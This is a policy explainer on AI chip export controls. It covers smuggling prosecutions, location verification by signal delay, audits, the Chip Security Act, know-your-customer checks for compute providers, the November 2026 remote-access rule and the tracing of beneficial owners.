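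In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, over servers worth more than $300 million. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports allegations that he shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 with paperwork naming permitted users there, then sent them on to buyers in China, including the Chinese government. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges a similar plan in another case, in which a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023.

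At the time of Lui's alleged shipments, an exporter could send such servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* adds that the American companies must meet reporting requirements to qualify for this exemption. Officials can therefore ask questions before a licensed shipment leaves, but they still depend on what the applicant writes in the application.

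Transit countries have begun to find chips as well. Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur's international airport on 15 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Officials said the servers were being sent from one Asian country to another, but named neither. They suspect a smuggling syndicate. The servers were in the airport's free trade zone, where goods can usually change planes without formally entering the country, so a register of chips in Malaysia might never have listed them. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

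### How much of the trade the cases explain

The Gatekeeper, Super Micro and Lui cases add up to about $2.96 billion. That would buy about 74,000 chips at $40,000 each, the price used in the CNAS proposal. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, so the three cases would account for about a quarter of the low estimate and less than 5% of the high one.

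This comparison is rough. Some of the money paid for other parts of the servers, and Gatekeeper's agents stopped many of the chips. However, a newer chip such as the B200 counts as more than one H100. Even if every chip had counted as two H100s, the total would be about 150,000, half of the low estimate. Either most smuggling has not led to charges or the estimates are too high, and we can't tell which from the prosecutions.

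### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, it began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Under chief executive Alice Huang, it committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips over a year. Megaspeed allegedly either sent chips to China or let Chinese companies use them remotely. The legal consequences would have been very different, because renting restricted chips to Chinese customers was largely legal until November 2026.

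The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) follows the timeline in the Commerce and Justice Departments' joint statement of 16 November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges.

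The inspection's findings are not public, so it is unclear whether the agents found the chips. The Singaporean police announced that they had found insufficient evidence that Huang committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. However, they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. Singapore has barred her from returning and is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that Huang left in August 2025.

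The case became a political scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), acknowledged an affair with her. US officials suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which China denies and Reuters could not verify. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Whether or not that report is accurate, the case illustrates a weakness of relying on the seller for evidence, since Nvidia held the sales records and had also earned money from the customer.

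The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List on 23 November. They now need a licence to receive American exports, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will probably refuse. Nvidia had banned Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes Republican Senator Pete Ricketts complaining that the department had yet to explain the delay.

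Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing does almost nothing to stop Megaspeed from buying Nvidia's processors, because most of them are made in Taiwan and Commerce left out the designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. Megaspeed would need a licence under that rule, and the listing means that officials start from a presumption of refusal. This argument is persuasive for the most powerful chips, but the gap McGuire describes remains for weaker foreign-made ones.

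### Whether the buyer has room for the chips

An AI chip is useful only with power and cooling, so a seller can ask whether a buyer has enough of both. The required power is approximately:

power needed = number of chips × power per chip

Megaspeed, a company about a year old, had agreed to buy $2 billion of chips. At $40,000 per chip, that is 50,000 chips, which would need about 74 megawatts at Epoch AI's figure of 1,472 watts per H100. This is about a quarter of the 290 megawatts that the cloud company CoreWeave added in 2024. The same calculation for Company-1's $2.5 billion of servers gives about 92 megawatts.

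Orders of this size should have raised doubts about where the chips were going, but they would not have proved smuggling. A new cloud company may rent space in other firms' buildings and may order chips a year before the buildings are ready. A HeadTopics headline reports that Indonesian police found empty server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary, which could mean that someone had removed the servers or that they had never arrived.

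Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China when the New York Times published its investigation, according to Shilov. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later asked publicly whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks. By then Nvidia had formed a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. In the Super Micro case, Nvidia said it expected its partners to comply strictly at every level and would keep working with the government. In none of these replies did Nvidia address whether Megaspeed had room for $2 billion of chips, which a seller could have checked most easily.

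Super Micro's staff appear to have asked Company-1 this question and received forged leases. The seller should therefore get the answer from someone other than the buyer. A landlord can confirm a lease, and an electricity company can confirm a connection. Power bills are better evidence, because they show whether the site uses as much electricity each month as 50,000 working chips would need.

A buyer can avoid the power test by claiming that the servers are in storage, but leaving servers unused is expensive. If the 2,107 servers counted in August 2025 had held eight chips each, as AI servers usually do, they would have cost about $670 million at the same price per chip. New chips come out about every year, and a real cloud company would want to rent out the servers before they lost their value. Unused servers in a warehouse are therefore a reason to come back a month later and ask again.

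### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification is a technical check of where a chip is, usually from the time that signals take to reach it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal can outrun light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way:

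200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore somewhere within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious regulator might allow for part of the route using radio, which travels at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. The limit would then be 1,500 kilometres, still well short of Shenzhen.

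Almost everything on a real network makes the chip look farther away than it is. Cables follow coasts and roads, and internet providers may send data through a third city because they have a cheap connection there. A chip 300 kilometres from the server could have a signal path of 900 kilometres. Busy routers add delay, and the chip needs time to prepare its answer. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the maximum distance.

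The limit still holds despite these delays, but it is less useful. The server can reduce their effect by sending many messages and keeping the fastest reply, since a busy router rarely delays all of them. It can also compare results with other servers. If a server in Singapore measures the chip as within 1,000 kilometres and one in Jakarta measures it as within 600, the chip must be where the two circles overlap.

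Subtracting a standard allowance for the chip's processing time gives a tighter limit on its distance, but a chip that responds faster than the allowance can be beyond that limit. If the regulator subtracts 2 milliseconds and a smuggler's chip can answer in 1, the chip can be up to 100 kilometres farther away than the limit. Not subtracting anything is safer where the border is far away.

The distance to the border matters more than the method's overall precision. A reply to a Bangkok server in 10 milliseconds doesn't rule out the southern tip of China's Yunnan province, a little over 800 kilometres away. Ruling it out would take a reply within about 8 milliseconds. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, and ordinary delays alone could easily take that long. The method works well for Singapore and Malaysia but poorly for northern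 Vietnam, unless the regulator puts a server in or very near the data centre.

A slow reply doesn't by itself show that a chip has been moved, because network congestion can also cause delay. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so relaying messages through a computer in Singapore won't make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. The smuggler would need a device in Singapore that could impersonate the chip, which is why the chip has to sign each reply with the secret key inside it. A capable state might be able to extract such keys, but a commercial smuggler would find extracting thousands of them much harder than printing thousands of labels.

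Some chips will not reply. They may have failed or been switched off by their owner, and some laboratories keep their machines off the internet for security. If a company has 10,000 chips, 5% fail each year and each replacement takes two weeks, about 19 chips will be out of service at any moment. A regulator can accept 20 unresponsive chips from this company as normal, but 500 would need an explanation.

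Officials also need to compare a chip's confirmed location with its licence. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments. If those sales resumed, an H200 in Shanghai could be legal or smuggled. The signal delay would be the same in either case, so officials would have to look up which chip had replied.

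Signal delay can't identify who is using a chip. If a Malaysian data centre rented its entire capacity to a company in Beijing, every chip would still pass the location check. The method also can't detect a sale between two companies in the same city.

### Audits and signed statements

The cheapest check is an attestation, a signed statement in which the buyer says who will use the chips and where. Attestations do little to stop a determined smuggler. In the Gatekeeper case, Hsu had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, and he exported them anyway. His signature still helped prosecutors, because it made it hard for him to claim he had not known the rule. Attestations mostly affect companies with a reputation and assets to lose, which shell companies don't have.

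An on-site audit produces better evidence if the auditor is honest and tests the right thing. The alleged failures in the Super Micro case were fairly basic: the auditors counted objects that looked like servers, the buyer knew they were coming, and one auditor did not visit the site. A government inspector has less reason than the seller's auditor to overlook a problem, but the defendants allegedly prepared replica servers for the government too. An American inspector abroad also needs the host country's cooperation, which takes time to arrange and makes a surprise visit difficult.

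Switching on a few servers would have exposed the replicas. The inspector would choose them at random, connect each one to power and check its chips' secret keys. On Epoch AI's figure, running a server with eight H100s takes about 12 kilowatts, which an inspector could supply from a small generator if the warehouse could not. If every server is a replica, testing one is enough. If only some are, the chance of catching at least one in a random sample is approximately:

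probability of detection = 1 − (1 − share of replicas)^number tested

If a tenth of 2,107 servers were replicas, testing 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% were replicas, the inspector would have to test about 280 for the same chance, which would take much longer. Random testing is therefore very good at detecting the wholesale substitution that prosecutors allege, but less good at detecting the gradual removal of a few servers at a time. The inspector must choose which servers to test, because a buyer who chose them could keep 29 real ones to present.

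Inspections and location checks work best together. The location check can cover every connected chip each day for very little money, and inspectors can use the results to choose which buildings to visit. There they can test equipment that has never been online, which the remote check can't reach. Sales records are still necessary, because an inspector who finds 2,000 real servers also needs to know that the buyer received 5,000.

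### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was considering a bill that would make some of these checks compulsory for exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text is clear on the main points. Exported AI chips covered by the bill would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. One mechanism would be enough, and the Commerce Department would choose which. It could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical measure or periodic audits at the approved destination.

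The committee's version of the bill has a slower timetable than the version introduced in May 2025. The last column below assumes that the bill becomes law in December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | 1 year after enactment | December 2027 |
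| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year after enactment | 2 years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Use of stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Commerce could act before these deadlines, but millions of chips could leave the factories before December 2030, and adding a hardware feature to a chip is harder after it has been sold. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, but would not require it to. Without that record, an inspector would have to ask the exporter or the buyer what should be in the building.

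Rehman's strongest criticism is of the word "periodic". An owner who knows when the auditors will arrive can prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Rehman therefore wants visits to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. The quoted text neither prevents Commerce from ordering surprise visits nor requires it to.

Supporters and opponents of the bill disagree about whether the technology is ready. Rehman guesses that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, lengthened the deadlines. Caution is reasonable because, although the delay measurement is simple, a national system would have to authenticate chips of several makes and generations, run trusted servers in many countries and handle false alarms when owners' machines are offline. An update that added the check to chips already in use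 could also introduce security flaws. The bill requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are feasible at the time.

Before its chief executive testified to Congress in December, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were, according to Lau and colleagues. This suggests that the largest seller considers some form of location verification workable now. It does not establish that the method would work against a hostile owner, since those providers presumably want to keep buying from Nvidia.

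The committee's text accepts audits, so Commerce could meet the first deadline without new technology, which also weakens the objection about feasibility. But the law would change very little if Commerce ordered the kind of scheduled audit that allegedly failed to detect a warehouse of replicas. The Act's usefulness depends heavily on which mechanism Commerce picks, and senators from both parties accuse the department of acting too slowly on Megaspeed.

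The Chip Security Act is most likely to pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version of the defence bill already includes it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga sponsor the Act in the House, where the leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the final text. President Trump had not endorsed the Act. On 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, as giving up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Negotiators were still circulating revised wording, so the final deadlines and options could differ from the March version.

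## Identifying who rents computing power

A register can record who owns a chip and a location check can confirm which building it is in, but neither shows who is using it. A register entry for Colossus 1 in Memphis would list xAI as the owner, although Anthropic decides what the machines compute. One tenant can also replace another over a weekend without anyone touching a server. The company that rents out the machines is the only party certain to deal with the tenant, so most proposals would require that company to identify its users.

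Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which come from banking, require a provider to verify who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require KYC checks by companies that rent out large amounts of compute. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

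### What the provider would ask

Egan and Heim would start the checks when a customer was about to use as much computation as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Only a handful of customers would have reached that level. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors. It would also identify the company's key staff and beneficial owners, and record each person's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who ultimately owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it.

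The provider would check these answers against government registries and ask in general terms what the computing power was for. If the customer planned to sublet, the provider would look into the subtenants too. The provider would keep checking after the contract began, since the customer might later buy more compute or use it for something other than the stated purpose.

Providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Signs of high risk would include being on a US sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, or requesting far more compute than leading models need. Some of the suggested signs are weak, because a customer can easily disguise an internet address, and a director's post at a foreign research institute is usually innocent.

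Another sign is an unclear source of funding. The customer might then have to explain where its money came from or lose access. This resembles an unexplained wealth order, except that the customer would lose a service rather than its property.

Egan and Heim prefer controls on rental to controls on sales, partly because a cloud company can shut out a tenant within minutes, whereas a government can't recall a chip after allowing its export. They propose that the government decide which customers providers must refuse. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would cost American cloud companies business and encourage China to build its own supply.

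*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for providers. Providers would keep records on domestic as well as foreign customers, verify some of what customers told regulators, and enforce the rules. If the law required a licence to develop a powerful model, for example, a provider would refuse to rent chips to a developer without one. It could also shut down an AI system that was spreading from machine to machine like a computer worm.

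Provenance and ownership requirements would also cover companies that supply their own computing power. A developer with its own data centre has no outside customer to identify, so an ordinary know-your-customer (KYC) rule would not cover it. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about 35% of the world's AI compute, and a rule that exempted internal use could leave out much of that.

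### What the provider can see

A provider can learn something about a customer's work without reading its code, because it knows how many chips the customer has, how they are connected and how long they run. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while demand for a chatbot varies with the time of day. Heim and colleagues think providers could use this kind of information to tell training from everyday use and to measure how much computation a customer has used.

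Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and the conversion is simple:

operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer's program achieves. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days and uses 16-bit numbers, for which each chip's peak is about 989.5 trillion operations per second. The program would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at full utilisation, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ at 40%, which is more realistic for training. The invoice lists the chips and the hours, but the provider has to measure or guess the number format and the utilisation. A cautious provider would assume full utilisation and report a few customers who had not reached the threshold.

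The purpose of the work is much harder to check. A customer could say it was modelling proteins while it trained a system for writing malicious software, and the two jobs might look alike to the provider. Heim and colleagues say providers can't currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Some cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which prevents even the provider from reading the customer's data. KYC checks can therefore produce good evidence of who rented the chips and how much computing power they used, but only weak evidence of what they used it for.

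### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made some of this identification compulsory. The rule was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers to hide. The second was President Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110. According to Heim and colleagues, it required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models.

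The proposed rule would have required American cloud companies to record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and to identify its beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of their services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They would only have had to verify that their other customers were American.

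The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's 2021 order did not depend on Biden's, so the department could still have completed the part of the rule on identifying customers. No final version was known as of early December 2026.

This leaves a gap. The November 2026 rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia creates a licensing problem for the data centre and its suppliers, but the rule doesn't apply if the company rents them in Texas. The 2024 proposal would have required an American provider to at least find out who the customer was.

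### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, regulates remote access to computing power by restricting what suppliers can send to data centres. It requires a licence to send advanced chips, servers, software or related technology to a foreign data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the rule can apply even if the supplier isn't certain.

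A server maker that sells 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway, for example, must ask for the results of the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to say or doesn't know, the law presumes that the maker knows of a forbidden use unless the maker resolves the doubt before shipping.

If all the tenants are Norwegian, the maker can ship without a licence but must warn the data centre that a later change may need one. Suppose that a year later the data centre signs a Chinese tenant for 1,000 of the chips. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, although the chips stay in their racks, and the operator must get a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware, and foreign data centres run by American companies are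 not exempt.

BIS will decide licence applications for rented compute case by case, while it starts from a presumption of refusal for most direct sales to the same companies.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

To calculate the rule's measure, "aggregate TPP", an operator adds up the TPP of every covered chip or server in the group, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

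The value of 15,832 for an H100, calculated earlier from its 8-bit speed, is consistent with the official definition, which National Law Review gives as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, so doubling the rate gives the usual count of operations per second. The chip's 16-bit speed gives the same result:

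989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Nvidia also advertises an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second, which the chip reaches only when it can skip many zeros in the data. US export rules exclude this speedup. An operator who used this higher figure by mistake would think 379 chips exceeded the threshold.

In fact, 757 H100s have 11,984,824 TPP and stay below the threshold. The 758th chip takes the total to 12,000,656. Newer chips reach it with fewer units, as National Law Review calculates from the makers' performance claims:

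| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so four racks are enough to reach the new threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice that threshold. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly nine times the power that 758 H100s need.

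The threshold measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim's measures total computation. The two measures can rank customers very differently. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for two years would stay under 12 million TPP, while one that rented 800 for a day would apparently exceed it, even though the first company would have had about 640 times as many chip-hours. Capacity is easier to check before a sale, but total computation is a better guide to how large a model a customer could have trained.

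The rule applies to computing capacity at one data centre or across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. If an operator provides a Chinese tenant with 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 at a linked site in Bergen, the total is about 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold. Without the link, each site would count separately at about 6.3 million TPP, and neither would exceed it. The distance between the sites doesn't matter, because a digital connection is enough to link them.

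Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not clearly settle whether computing power rented by unrelated customers should be added together. For example, three Chinese companies that each rent 300 H100s in one building have about 4.7 million TPP each and 14.2 million in total. Since the rule refers to access for "companies", in the plural, a careful operator would use the total until BIS says otherwise.

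### The customer's customer

A restricted company could try to avoid the rule by paying someone else to rent the chips. BIS therefore covers compute provided "to or for" such a company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this includes compute provided to a permitted customer that trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to it.

The last of these is very broad. A French AI company might rent chips in Norway to run its own chatbot and sell access to a manufacturer in Shenzhen. Read literally, the rule would treat the French company as providing a model to a restricted company. It is unclear how much of the French company's capacity would then count towards the 12 million, or how the Norwegian provider would learn about the sale. Heim and colleagues' definition of compute providers, by contrast, excludes services that sell access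 to ready-made models.

The supplier must also ask about any direct or indirect ownership or control of the customer, even though the need for a licence depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If a Shanghai fund owned 30% of a Singapore company and Singaporean founders owned the rest, the ultimate parent might well be in Singapore, but the check should still reveal the fund. BIS wants to prevent Chinese groups from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructuring. Holland & Knight thinks the agency may be considering control as well as ownership when it identifies the ultimate parent, which would bring more companies under the rule.

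Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), written for companies that own or finance data centres, recommends contracts that forbid restricted use and resale and give the operator the right to audit, suspend and terminate. A dishonest reseller might sign anyway, but the operator could then stop serving it without breaking the contract.

### Services already running

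BIS did not exempt contracts already in force. A data centre that was providing "significant" compute to restricted companies before 19 November 2026 must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. If an operator files in December and BIS has not replied by the deadline, the operator will have to choose between cutting off a tenant and risking future export restrictions. The rule doesn't define "significant" here, although WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to mean the 12 million threshold.

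BIS now says that a 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for" a Chinese company already applied when such a company used more than half of a data centre's compute. If a Chinese tenant rents 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s, it has 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but it uses 60% of the site, so the older restriction would apply. On BIS's reading, some rentals that Chinese companies and their landlords thought lawful before November 2026 involved illegal exports. BIS encourages companies that broke the restriction to report themselves.

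Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about these earlier arrangements contestable. The agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, an unpassed bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access. WilmerHale infers that BIS may lack authority for parts of the new rule. The agency probably has a stronger legal basis for licensing chip shipments than for treating a new tenancy as a transfer.

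### The exemption for recommender systems

Compute that serves only a "commercial recommender system" needs no licence under the new data-centre control if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank or suggest products and content for users, for example in an online shop or a video app. A system that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify. In the report, the supplier names the customer, gives the aggregate TPP and describes its checks.

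The exemption would be hard to enforce. A Chinese video company could rent 5,000 chips to rank clips and use some of them at night to train a language model. The provider might notice a change in the pattern of use, but ranking systems also need training, and an outsider who sees only chip-hours and network traffic could struggle to tell the two kinds of training apart. The provider's report would then depend largely on what the customer said.

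The exemption's scope is also uncertain. Katten points out that one passage in the rule's preamble contradicts the exemption by letting operators that serve recommender systems continue for only 90 days before they need a licence. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Licences for five countries

Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil require the separate licence regardless of how the buyer will use them. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, and it can add others. Officials will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far it cooperates with BIS.

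The exemption for companies based in the United States, and for their subsidiaries, depends on monthly reports from the supplier. Each report must identify:

- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date

The report is due on the first business day of the following month. These reports will give BIS part of a chip register for some of the countries where it most wants one. But they record quantities, and the published list of their contents does not include serial numbers or later repairs and losses. An inspector could learn from them that an American company's Johor data centre had received 4,000 chips, but not whether a particular chip was one of them.

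The exemption for American buyers does not cover customers who rent computing power from them. An American cloud company that rented 800 H100s in its Singapore data centre to a Chinese group would still need a licence under the data-centre control.

### One customer, several providers

Each provider sees only the computing power it sells. A Chinese company could rent 500 H100s from each of four unconnected operators. Each operator would provide about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the customer would have 31.7 million in total. None of the operators would have broken the rule or had any obvious way to know about the other rentals.

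Splitting the work slows the training of a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and the connections between sites are slow. But copies of a finished model can each answer their own users without contacting the others, so four separate groups of 500 chips can run them nearly as well as one group of 2,000. The limit is therefore least effective against a company that already has a model and wants to run it at scale.

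American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Customers evaded this rule by splitting their money across accounts and days, a practice called structuring, which Congress then made a crime. Egan and Heim expect similar evasion in the cloud and suggest that providers share information about customers, but they warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. They ask the government to publish guidance on what it would allow.

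Providers could avoid much of the antitrust problem by reporting to a government office instead of to each other. The office would need reports on customers well below the threshold so that it could add up each customer's rentals across providers. If providers reported everyone renting at least a tenth of the threshold, a customer would have to use more than ten providers to exceed the threshold without being reported. A tenth of a 12 million TPP threshold is about 76 H100s. A lower reporting level would make it harder to hide large rentals, but more small customers would have to hand over their details.

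Providers would also all have to identify customers in the same way. A group that rented through four subsidiaries would look like four customers unless each report named the ultimate parent. Some providers might count reserved chips, while others counted chips in use or chip-hours, so the office would have to prescribe one unit and one reporting period. It would also need reports from foreign providers, including some whose countries' privacy laws might forbid sending the data to Washington.

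### Cost, privacy and enforcement

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect checks on compute customers to cost far less, because the threshold they propose would affect few customers and the largest providers have the staff to do the work.

This reply is weaker for the November 2026 rule, which has a much lower threshold. If unrelated restricted customers count together, a hundred Chinese-owned companies with eight H100s each would exceed it, so an operator would have to check the ownership of nearly every customer at least once. Large cloud companies can automate much of this, but a new one with 20 employees may find it easier to turn away any customer with complicated ownership.

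Privacy is a more serious concern for the people behind a customer than for its code. Egan and Heim's scheme would not involve looking at anyone's data, but it would create files of directors' and owners' home addresses and identity numbers. The November 2026 rule adds a commercial risk, because the data centre must pass information about its customers to its hardware supplier, which may also supply or invest in its rivals. The supplier mainly needs to know how the data centre carried out its checks and whether they found restricted owners. An independent auditor could confirm this without giving the supplier a full customer list, although the Super Micro case shows why the choice of auditor matters.

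Developers could also move to countries with weaker oversight, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. The United States has an unusual advantage because its export rules follow American-designed chips abroad, so moving from a cloud company in Malaysia to one in Kazakhstan doesn't avoid the control. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements. BIS has less influence over providers that use Chinese-made or smuggled chips. If American controls made Chinese chips the easier choice for ordinary customers, the United States would also become unable to monitor much legitimate use, which Egan and Heim feared would result from a blanket ban.

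Enforcement will depend on BIS, a fairly small agency. Judging by the share of its 2023 budget that the CNAS proposal would have used, BIS had about $229 million for all its export-control work. The 2024 federal budget allotted the same amount, and 350 staff, to the US Treasury office that oversees bank reporting. BIS now also has to review licence applications for five more countries, decide on existing services before February and read the monthly reports. The presumption against data centres whose operators don't answer questions saves BIS some work, because suppliers must do the first round of questioning at their own expense.

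A small staff can still improve compliance if companies expect penalties. American regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, a small sum for a large bank, and reporting rose sharply across the industry, though customers also became better at avoiding the reports.

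## Tracing the owner behind companies, leases and autonomous AI systems

A cloud company that checks a customer usually gets the name of another company, which may belong to a third. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Finding that person requires calculating ownership shares, reviewing many documents, and sometimes judging who actually makes the decisions.

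### Shares, votes and chains

An investigator starts with the company's list of shareholders. If a shareholder is itself a company, the investigator gets that company's list too, and continues until each branch ends in a person, a government or a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Under the most common test, the investigator then looks for anyone who owns at least 25% of the original company.

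Suppose that Ms Tan owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a data-centre company. Multiplying the two stakes gives her share of the data-centre company:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36%

In economic terms she owns just over a third of the business. But she can outvote everyone else in the holding company, and the holding company can outvote everyone else in the data-centre company. This lets her choose the data centre's directors and, through them, its tenants, so a control test would treat the whole data-centre company as hers.

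Both tests identify Ms Tan in this case. If she adds more companies to the chain, each owning 60% of the next, only the control test does:

| Companies in the chain | Her multiplied share of the last one | At least 25%? | Does she control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 36% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 21.6% | No | Yes |
| 4 | about 13% | No | Yes |

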